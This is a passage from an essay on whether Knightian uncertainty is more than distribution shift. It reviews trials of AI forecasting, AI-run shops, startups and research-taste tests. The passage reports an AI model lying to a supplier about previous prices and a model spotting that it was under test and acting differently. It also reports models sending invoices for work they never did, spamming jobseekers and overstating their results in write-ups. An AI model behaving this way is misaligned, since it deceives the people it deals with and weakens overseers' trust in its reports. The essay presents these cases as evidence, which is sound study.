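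This is 7 if the reward model is always right and 6.25 if it is right 90% of the time. At 60% it is 4, so the owner might as well play safe, and below 60% the reward model does harm.

The case for leaving payoffs to people therefore depends on how accurate reward models are in unfamiliar cases. In 2025 researchers at the Allen Institute for AI released RewardBench 2, a test that uses new prompts written by people. Reward models scored about 20 percentage points lower on average than on the original RewardBench. But in most of the new test models must pick the best of four answers, and in the old one they picked the better of two, so a model that guessed would score 25 points lower. The drop is therefore weak evidence that reward models are less accurate in unfamiliar cases.

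*Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more direct test, which checks whether reward models recognise correct answers that are very unlike the usual ones. If accuracy fell from 90% to 60% on such answers, a learned payoff would be worthless in the example above, but it would have failed for the same reason as any other prediction far from its data.

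### Are the futures computable?

Townsend, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Futures Computable?*, argue that AI is also limited in prediction itself. They divide Knightian uncertainty into four linked problems: actor ignorance, practical indeterminism, agentic novelty and competitive recursion. For the shop owner, these might mean that she lacks information, events are too intricate for her to calculate, people invent things nobody has listed, and rivals respond to her and to each other's responses. They argue that AI's usefulness to entrepreneurs depends on how well it handles all four problems, each of which contains areas of *computational irreducibility*.

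A process is computationally irreducible if running it is the fastest way to find out what it will do. A standard example, Rule 30, is a simple program that fills a grid with black and white cells one row at a time. Nobody knows a shortcut for finding the colour of the middle cell in the billionth row. But about half of the middle cells that people have computed are black, so someone betting on a distant one can reasonably use even odds. A process can therefore be irreducible and still involve only risk in Knight's sense.

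To show that AI can't help an entrepreneur, Townsend and colleagues would also need to show that rough frequencies can't be estimated, or are too rough to be useful. Irreducibility limits people in the same way, because an entrepreneur has no shortcut for predicting her rivals' decisions either.

Four scholars replied in the same journal, the *Academy of Management Review*, with *Artificial intelligence forces us to rethink Knightian uncertainty* (Ramoglou, Schaefer and colleagues, 2024). Two of them, Stratos Ramoglou and Yanto Chandra, also wrote the *Journal of Management Studies* article with Qian Jin on telling real opportunities from plausible ones. The three reject the "fatalistic" view that nobody can do this sensibly before the results are known. Their rules of thumb for eliminating bad ideas follow the work of the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer.

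The advice is sensible, but it weakens the case for keeping machines out of such decisions, because a rule such as "never spend more than a tenth of your savings on an untested product" is easy to program. Agrawal and colleagues make the same point about rules of thumb in general. Weiser and von Krogh, in *Artificial intelligence and radical uncertainty*, go further and expect AI to help at most stages, from scanning for changes to modelling scenarios, though with people still deciding.

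### Training for a fixed world

Lehman and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning neglects robustness to Knightian uncertainty, which they define as the ability to succeed, or at least fail gracefully, in situations nobody could foresee. They attribute this neglect to how researchers set up the learning problem, in which the standard mathematics describes a fixed world.

Designers usually assume that a program will work in the same environment it trained in. The program usually also discounts later rewards. If it discounts by 1% a step, a loss 1,000 steps away has a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so the program would accept a loss of a million points at that distance to gain 44 points now. Some programs maximise average reward instead, but the theory behind them often assumes that they can recover from any mistake. Training also tends to treat each attempt as separate. A robot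 might learn to finish a task slightly faster by straining its motors, because the wear hardly matters within one attempt. Designers who test one self-driving car at a time can overlook the danger that hundreds of copies will fail in the same rare weather.

Designers can relax each of these assumptions. Lehman and colleagues reply that someone must still anticipate what might change, and usually express it as a number. Adding noise to a simulated camera does not prepare a car for a new kind of road user. Training on many tasks, which researchers call *meta-learning*, may only teach a program to identify which familiar task it faces.

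They go too far in suggesting that the mathematics itself rules out the unforeseen. A designer could in principle let a program consider every environment a computer could simulate, as Solomonoff did for predictions. Their criticism is more justified for the programs that people can actually build.

One of their examples is a mushroom of an unknown kind that looks like a mixture of edible ones. A network might classify it as edible, but a sensible person would leave it alone. Ordinary expected payoffs can also explain her caution. If a meal is worth 1 and a fatal poisoning is worth −10,000, she should eat the mushroom only if its chance of being deadly is below about 0.01%. With these payoffs, a program that gave the mushroom a 99% chance of being edible would also reject it. The program would accept the mushroom if it wrongly put that chance at 99.999%, so the problem in this example is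 overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs.

Lehman and colleagues think evolution shows that something better is possible. Zebra mussels from Europe reached the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the 1980s and spread rapidly, although nothing had prepared them for North America. Evolution keeps producing varied organisms, many of which create new problems for the others, and those that can't cope die out. They contrast this method, *diversify and filter*, with the usual practice of anticipating problems and training one program to solve them.

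But people notice the mussels because they succeeded, and overlook the many animals that died in ballast tanks or soon after leaving them. Trilobites thrived for over 200 million years before dying out. Evolution copes with surprises because it produces an enormous number of variants and can continue even if nearly all of them fail. Unlike an investor with a hundred small companies, a shop owner with one house can't copy this method.

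### The case for distribution shift

Lehman and colleagues describe the world as being in "a constant state of bubbling creative distribution shift". Teppo Felin uses similar language in *Can AI Do Strategy?*, a debate published by Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues (2026), when he argues that AI cannot do strategy because anything really new is "out of distribution for AI systems trained on historical data". If these critics are describing the problem correctly, machine-learning researchers already have a theory of it.

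In 2010 Shai Ben-David and colleagues published a limit on how badly a learned rule can do on new data. For a rule that answers yes or no,

error on new cases ≤ error on old cases + D + J

D measures how far the new inputs differ from the old ones. Any two rules from the same family, such as two neural networks of the same design, disagree on some fraction of the old inputs and some fraction of the new ones. D is the largest difference between those two fractions for any such pair. Estimating D does not require knowing the right answers. J is the lowest total error, on old cases plus new cases, that any single rule in the family could achieve.

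Suppose the owner's program predicts whether a product will sell out and is wrong about 5% of old products. If D is 12% and J is 3%, it will be wrong about at most 20% of new ones. Now suppose the new products look just like the old ones, but customers' tastes have completely reversed. D is zero because the inputs are the same, but the program is now wrong 95% of the time. Any rule's errors on old and new products now add up to 100%, so J is 100% and the limit is useless.

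Estimating J requires correct answers for some new cases. Without them, we can only assume that one rule could work well for both old and new cases.

On the deflationary view, "Knightian uncertainty" is an old name for situations in which D is large or nobody knows J. A follower of Knight could accept the formula and reply that Knight was talking about J, a number that matters and that no record contains. The two sides would then disagree mainly about terminology.

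The formula does not support the stronger claim that a learned rule must fail. It gives an upper limit, so a large D or an unknown J removes the guarantee of success without making failure likely. A rule fitted to cold desserts might predict sales of mango ice cream very well, even if nobody could have guaranteed this beforehand.

### Five possible differences

If Knightian uncertainty is more than distribution shift, it should have some feature that the theory of shift leaves out, even after researchers widen their definition of shift.

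A model may omit an outcome, as in Savage's small worlds. The usual definition of distribution shift doesn't cover this, but a wider one can if it starts from everything the program could observe, such as every possible text. News of a ban on the sweetener is then a text that was absent from the old data, and its arrival is a shift. The wider definition doesn't supply probabilities for the missing outcomes.

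Missing options are harder to notice. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* models firms that let AI systems choose their business models from huge catalogues. Each system learns only from the results of what its firm does. Suppose one option earns 10, and the system estimates that another would earn 8 when it would really earn 15. If trying the second option seems too costly, the system keeps choosing the first and predicts its results almost perfectly. The data it receives don't shift, but it never finds the better option. Researchers could still count this as a shift between the options the firm tried and those it did not.

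In the same model, a human manager can restart the search by adding a business model that was not in the catalogue, but has little reason to do so while profits are high. The model assumes that people have this ability rather than deriving it. Firms run by people also get stuck, for instance when managers set aside too little time for improvements whose benefits they have never seen.

A decision may concern a single case, such as one factory, while the error in Ben-David's formula is an average over many. The wider definition formally covers the factory, because a researcher can treat it as a future with only one case. But a flexible family of rules will contain two that agree on almost every old case and disagree about this factory, so D is close to 100% and the limit is useless. To get a useful number, she has to place the factory in a class of similar decisions, which is Knight's problem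 of classification. Tomorrow's strawberry order also happens only once, but similar orders came before it, so the difficulty with the factory comes from the lack of similar cases.

The future may depend on what the decision maker does. This is a more difficult kind of distribution shift, but performative prediction already treats it as one, caused by the decision rule itself. Prat (2019), in *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"*, gives the example of university admissions, where an industry of consultants studies the criteria and advises applicants on how to meet them. If a university changes its algorithm, applicants will change what they do at school. Like Lucas, he recommends modelling their responses, since no data exist on how people behave under a rule that nobody has used.

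Unknown payoffs are harder to treat as distribution shift. Two owners can face the same odds and prizes and be right to choose differently, like Bernoulli's rich man and pauper, even though the data is the same for both. Researchers can widen the definition of distribution shift by using a reward model to predict payoffs, so that an unfamiliar outcome counts as a shift in the model's inputs. This works when the payoff already exists. For example, Prat's university doesn't know how admitting students with high grades will affect its reputation in thirty years, but that is largely a prediction problem whose answer takes a long time to arrive. If an owner has yet to decide how much her house matters to her, however, there is no right answer to predict. The wider definition therefore leaves out some unknown payoffs, but Knight's own argument was about probabilities and took the entrepreneur's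 payoff as already measured in money.

Finally, the owner may have no second try, like the learner facing two buttons, one of which ends the game. A designer can widen the loss to include everything the learner loses by being destroyed, but that doesn't reveal which button is fatal. Most distribution shift doesn't pose this problem. A supermarket whose forecasts fail can collect a few weeks of new sales and refit its program. The owner could do the same if she were able to test the drink cheaply, but if she has to mortgage her house first, the data that would correct her mistake arrive after it has ruined her.

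Knightian uncertainty could then mean distribution shift that nobody can measure or correct before the decision. It would not be a separate cause of error, but the category would still be useful to someone deciding whether to trust a machine, because it covers the cases in which the usual remedies come too late.

### People have the same limits

None of these differences depends on the decision maker being a machine. Felipe Csaszar, who opposes Felin in the same debate, writes that "humans, too, learn only from the data of past experiences".

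Felin replies with the argument he and Holweg made, that people form theories that go beyond the data. If so, people make better use of the past than machines do. This is a claim about skill, which could be true of some machines and false of later ones, and it does not follow from the lack of similar cases.

People may also have inherited useful habits. Lehman and colleagues mention toads, which try to eat small moving things and avoid large ones, and mice, which fear open spaces. Evolution tested these habits for far longer than any company has kept records. But they still reflect past conditions, and a habit like fearing open spaces is little help in choosing a drink.

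A better argument for people is that they differ. Suppose 100 entrepreneurs each have a 2% chance of seeing that a strange new product will work. If their views are independent, the chance that at least one sees it is about 87%. If they all ask the same AI model, that chance may stay close to 2%. Society can then lose good ideas even if the model is as good as any single entrepreneur. This is a reason to keep many kinds of decision maker in an economy, including different models, but not a reason for the shop owner to trust her own view over the model's.

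### A very wide reference class

A language model has learned from accounts of product launches in many countries and centuries, while the owner knows of perhaps a dozen launches. Her drink may be unlike anything in her notebook and still resemble many things in the model's training data. Lehman and colleagues accept that large networks trained on such broad data cover a surprising range of situations, and that many everyday uses may not require much robustness to the unforeseen.

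A model can also learn about unfamiliar situations as a class. Even if its training data never mention a particular mushroom, they contain many warnings against eating unknown ones. They probably also include accounts of new products that failed, and of firms that tested theirs on a small scale first. Lehman and colleagues note that training data even include Knight's own ideas, though they doubt that learning about uncertainty is enough to make a model handle it well.

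A wide class can also mislead. Suppose that 20 out of 100 new drinks succeed, and that journalists write about 15 of the successes but only 10 of the failures. A reader of those articles would put the success rate at 60%, and more articles written in the same way would make her more confident in that figure. Having more classes to choose from doesn't settle which one the drink belongs in.

The records leave out much that the owner knows, such as which customers would try anything once. She can tell the model some of this. The rest, which she can't put into words, gives her an advantage, but that advantage comes from having more information and might disappear if the model could watch the shop for a year.

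### What would tell the two views apart

Both views predict that machines will do worse on new kinds of decision than on familiar ones, so another example of this would settle nothing. They differ on some other results:

| Test | If it is only distribution shift | If it is something more |
|---|---|---|
| Compare decisions equally far from the training data | Machines do no worse, relative to people, on decisions that experts call unique | Machines do worse on the unique ones |
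| Train on broader data | Errors on new kinds of decision keep falling | Those errors level off, while errors on familiar decisions keep falling |
| Give people and machines the same records and the same chance to ask questions and run trials | Most of any human advantage disappears | People keep a clear advantage |
| Ask models trained only on old texts to judge ideas from later years | Better models pick out more of the ideas that worked | Even the best models do no better than chance on ideas that broke with the texts |

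Researchers comparing decisions at equal distances would have to choose a measure of distance before seeing the results. Otherwise anyone who disliked the outcome could say that the unique decisions had been further away. They would need about 200 decisions in each group to detect a gap of 10 percentage points between success rates near 50%, since the gap would then equal two standard errors.

Csaszar wants strategy researchers to build standard tests, such as predicting how share prices will react to companies' announcements. The tests would supply enough cases, but most would have many precedents. A machine could score well on them and still be poor at deciding whether to build a factory unlike any other.

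Felin describes Ranke-4B, a family of models from the University of Zurich trained only on texts up to cutoff dates between 1913 and 1946. He sees it as a way to test his thought experiment about a model from Galileo's time. A fair test would include ideas that failed as well as ideas that worked, since a model that praised every new idea would also have praised the Wright brothers. With 50 of each, a model that guessed would be right about half the time, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. A poor score from a model this small would be weak evidence about larger ones, but a good score would count heavily against the claim that a model trained on the past cannot handle anything new.

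Companies' behavior will be a less reliable guide. A separate essay introducing the journal's special issue, also called *Can AI Do Strategy?*, predicts that AI will enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure rather than where the reasoning is deepest. If so, boards may keep deciding about new factories themselves long after AI could do it better, because they would have too few results to tell.

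## From 2023: AI systems tried on one-off decisions

Boards may have too few results from new factories to compare people with AI, but since 2023 researchers have been collecting results on smaller decisions by asking AI systems to forecast events, run shops, advise business owners and choose research directions. The trials vary in how new the cases were and how soon anyone learned the outcome, and only some gave people the same task.

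### Forecasts that nobody could look up

*ForecastBench* (2024) uses a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions, all about events that are still undecided when forecasters answer, so the outcomes can't be in any model's training text. It compares AI systems with the public and with *superforecasters*, people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments.

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*. For a forecast p it is

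(p − o)²

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 80%, her expected score is 0.16, but it would be 0.20 if she said 60%. Forecasters therefore do best by giving their honest opinion. An average over hundreds of events gives the kind of track record that Knight suggested for managers.

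Superforecasters clearly beat the best language model in the original test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* later gave GPT-4.5 a score of 0.101 and superforecasters 0.081 (lower is better), and projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. AI seems to have caught up slightly sooner. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models.

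About half of the argument over this result is about the type of question. Computers generate *dataset questions* from series such as share prices and economic statistics, and most of the answer can be found in the long record of past values. *Market questions* come from prediction platforms and often concern novel events. Cassi's system ranked above the median superforecaster on market questions too, which no AI system had done before.

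Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. In April 2026, its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* pointed out that superforecasters led the nearest AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions, on a scale where higher is better, but that lead had gone by July. Its *Not So Fast* raises an objection that is harder to answer, which is that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. The institute accepts that this estimate becomes less reliable with time, and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

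### Copying the price

Forecasters who answer ForecastBench's market questions get the current market price, which is itself a forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculated how much their answers improved on that price. By 11 August ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 of them had done worse on these questions than the price they received. None had reliably done better. The two that came closest were a Cassi system and the superforecasters' median.

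A forecaster could therefore outscore most of the others by copying the price. Since the price sums up what many traders think, a good score on market questions is weak evidence that a system or a superforecaster can judge a new event independently. The shop owner would have no price to copy for her new drink.

Live tournaments at least compare AI with people who are forecasting at the same time. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, sets a team of professional forecasters against a team of the best AI bots. Its scores depend on the logarithm of the probability that each side gave to what actually happened. On a yes-or-no question, a gap of 20 points means that one side gave the actual result about 61% when the other gave it 50%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the bots' average score against the professionals:

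| Season | Bots' score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The latest gap is far too small to separate from luck, and four of the ten professionals still finished above every bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in another Metaculus contest, the Summer 2026 Cup. De Neufville works with a company that makes AI forecasters, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

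These results are good evidence that AI can match skilled people at forecasting events that each happen only once. They are less informative about events without precedents. For example, a central bank's interest rate decision next month will happen only once, but the bank has made hundreds of similar decisions.

Progress in AI may be a better example of something with few useful precedents. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. In November AI helped produce a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. One miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, but repeated misses in the same direction suggest that the forecasters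 relied too much on the slower progress of the past. Both people and AI systems made this mistake, so it is no reason to prefer either.

### Questions that begin with "if"

A business owner mostly needs *conditional* forecasts. The shop owner wants to know how much she would sell if she launched the drink, and how she would do if she didn't. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought AI was improving but still behind the best superforecasters.

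Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a shop owner who is deciding whether to launch a drink. Suppose she would launch it only in a hot summer. A forecaster could correctly predict that her shop will be busier if she launches, even though the heat would be the reason. To decide, she needs to know what the launch itself would change, but she will only ever see what happens with it or what happens without it.

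In the real world, nobody can go back and see how a different decision would have turned out. Researchers at the institute are trying to get around this with *Freeciv*, a strategy game. They can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see the results of both choices. But the game has fixed rules that its programmers wrote, so a good score would not show that a model can work out the effects of something nobody has thought of.

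### A shop in an office fridge

Unlike a forecaster, a shopkeeper has to act on a probability, not just state it. To test whether AI could do this, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put a version of the company's Claude model in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, helped set up the shop and restocked the shelves. Claude chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic's employees.

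In the first phase, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, the shop lost money. Anthropic describes many of Claude's bad decisions. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claude replied that it would keep the request in mind. Claude sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could take one for free, and kept the price after a customer pointed this out. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic's employees, who were about 99% of its customers. When someone questioned this, it announced that it would end the discounts, but started them again within days.

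None of these decisions required foresight, and the relevant facts were available for most of them. A manager who can see that a cube cost more than its price doesn't need records of similar cubes to know that selling it would lose money. So the failures are poor evidence that AI lacks the judgment Knight described.

Several were also easy to fix. For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave them better tools, including a display of what each item had cost, and made the shopkeeper check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a loss became rare. An AI chief executive helped much less. It cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled refunds and approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses, much as two forecasting models trained on the same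 records can make the same mistake.

Some weaknesses remained. An engineer asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price agreed now, and both AIs were ready to sign until another employee mentioned that a 1958 law bans such contracts. The law is public, so a model could have looked it up, but nothing prompted it to check, as with the hiker's missing shelter.

Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which made them treat customers like friends. If so, the shopkeeper gave too much weight to pleasing people and too little to profit, which is a mistake about payoffs rather than a lack of data about shops. The mistake mattered more when customers learned to exploit it. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) mentions that Wall Street Journal reporters had manipulated a similar machine into giving away its entire stock.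 Ordinary sales records contain few customers like that, and the machine's own behaviour encouraged them, which is the kind of problem Lucas described.

### A simulated year

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a year. The model finds suppliers, haggles by email and sets prices. Sales depend on factors such as price, weather and season. Suppliers may cheat, deliver late or go out of business.

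GPT-6 Astra leads Vending-Bench with an average of $15,515 at the end of the year. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol made $14,428, Grok 4.7 made $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235. An earlier Grok model had finished with $35. The previous Claude Opus had made about $2,000 more than Opus 5.5, so new versions are not always better.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times as much as the best model. The estimate does not come from people running the machine.

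Most decisions in the simulation resemble earlier ones, and the model soon receives their results, which suits a learned decision rule. Several kinds of error remain. For example, Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower amounts. A real shop might lose its supplier over such a lie. The simulation's score counts only the money in the bank at the end, so it is up to the model to consider any other consequences of lying. Lying was not necessary for a high score, since Andon Labs never saw GPT-6 Astra do it.

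*AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test and remembered reading the paper about it. The model treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and suspected that customers' complaints were test questions. It placed only small orders, so it paid more than the wholesale price, and it finished twelfth.

Fable was right that it was in a test, and it remembered some of how the test worked correctly. This extra data seems to have hurt it. It classed a supplier's bankruptcy as an examiner's trick, but classing it as an ordinary business problem would have been more useful, because a test of business skill rewards the same response as a real business. This is Knight's problem of classification again, although a person who suspected a hidden camera might behave just as oddly.

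### Real customers

AI managers have done worse in real shops than in the simulation. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes Luna, which runs a shop in San Francisco for Andon Labs. Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of a policy it had written. According to a report that Slashdot summarises, there were no customers in the shop, which was losing money fast. In Stockholm, an AI called Mona runs a café that makes fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the AI costs at least as much as the café takes in, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026).

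Nobody ran a similar café with a human manager for comparison. Many people lose money on cafés, so a loss alone does not show that a person would have done better.

Starting a business is closer to what Knight had in mind than running an existing one. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave each of seven models $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for over $12,000 for work it had not done, which the experimenters cancelled at once. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 jobseekers' addresses and sent them spam. Another model was idle for more than 40 hours in a row.

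Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which came out in December 2026, set stricter rules. Three models each invented and ran five businesses, with $1,000 for each business. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, explains that the models could not contact strangers to sell to them, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to offer something that customers could not get from a chatbot. All 15 businesses lost money:

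| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

The losses exclude the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least, and a business that did nothing would have beaten it. Spending little may have been the right decision if none of its ideas were any good. But a ranking by profit over three days can't distinguish a model that correctly rejects bad ideas from one that is too cautious to try good ones.

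Fable's five businesses took in $698 and spent about $1,710. Their advertisements turned 1.7% of clicks into sales, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At the human rate, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, and the businesses would almost have broken even, provided the extra orders cost nothing to fill. Most of the revenue came from funeral programmes and energy reports for building permits, which people have sold for years. Fable seems to have been worse than people at the familiar task of selling to visitors, so the newness of the business explains little of the loss.

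The test also lasted only 77 hours, and few human founders make a profit that quickly. No human founders took part. No business could lose more than $1,000 of Andon Labs' money, so the test doesn't show how a model would choose if a mistake could make someone lose their house.

### Advice to business owners in Kenya

An owner can also ask AI for advice and still make the decision. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, a five-month randomised trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. One group could ask a GPT-4-based mentor for advice over WhatsApp, and the other received a standard business guide. Random assignment matters here because owners who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't.

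On average, the mentor made no detectable difference to revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial did about 15% better with it than they would have without it, while those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8% worse.

Both stronger and weaker owners used the mentor. Otis and colleagues suggested that the weaker ones did worse because they asked for help with much harder problems. Another possible reason is that stronger owners were better at telling which suggestions suited their business. In that case the advice was like a machine's long list of ideas, which is useful only to someone who can screen them well enough. A better model might solve the harder problems, but an owner who can't tell good advice from bad would still need help choosing.

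The trial compared AI advice with a printed guide, so it can't show whether a human mentor would have done better, or whether the AI would have done better by making the decisions itself. It also used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Still, the trial gives a reason not to judge AI by its average effect, because owners of struggling shops, who have the least room for a costly mistake, were more likely to lose from the advice.

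### Choosing what to research

A researcher who picks a project also commits time and money before knowing whether it will work. Some recent tests of skill at picking projects gave people and AI the same task, unlike the trials with shops.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent ran them. The study compared it with the best attempt at each problem by any of 24 recruited experts, a demanding standard because the best of several attempts is usually lucky as well as skilful. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power, needing about 43 hours of computing for what took the best expert 100 hours. The efficiency of AI on these tasks had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

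The problems were open-ended, but the result of each experiment helped in choosing the next. Opus 5.5 was in the position of an owner who can run many small trial batches.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI set a harder task. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found and that the models had never seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but still did not fully solve the task.

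This is one of the few trials in which the answer was new to the models but people had already found it. The models also got feedback from their experiments, so feedback alone was not enough. But the comparison favours people, because Epoch AI chose a method that had worked, much as Felin and Holweg chose the Wright brothers. The newer models' results suggest that the problem was partly missing information, since knowing the method helped, and partly difficulty carrying it out.

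In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton removed the experiments. They showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Guessing on 92 pairs would score 50% on average, with a standard error of about 5 points, so 60% is only just distinguishable from guessing. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

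Models that are very good at choosing the next experiment can be poor at choosing between two plans on paper. Choosing between plans is closer to the decision that Knight's manufacturer faced, because there is no feedback until someone has committed to one. It is also the clearest case here of people outperforming models on the same task. Newer models have not improved at it, which counts against the expectation that general progress will close every gap.

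But the experts' labels are opinions about which proposal is better, not records of which one worked. A model with better judgment than the experts would lose points for disagreeing with them, and people may score 77% partly because they had the same training and follow the same fashions. To find out whose judgment is better, someone would have to carry out both proposals in many pairs and compare the results, which could take years.
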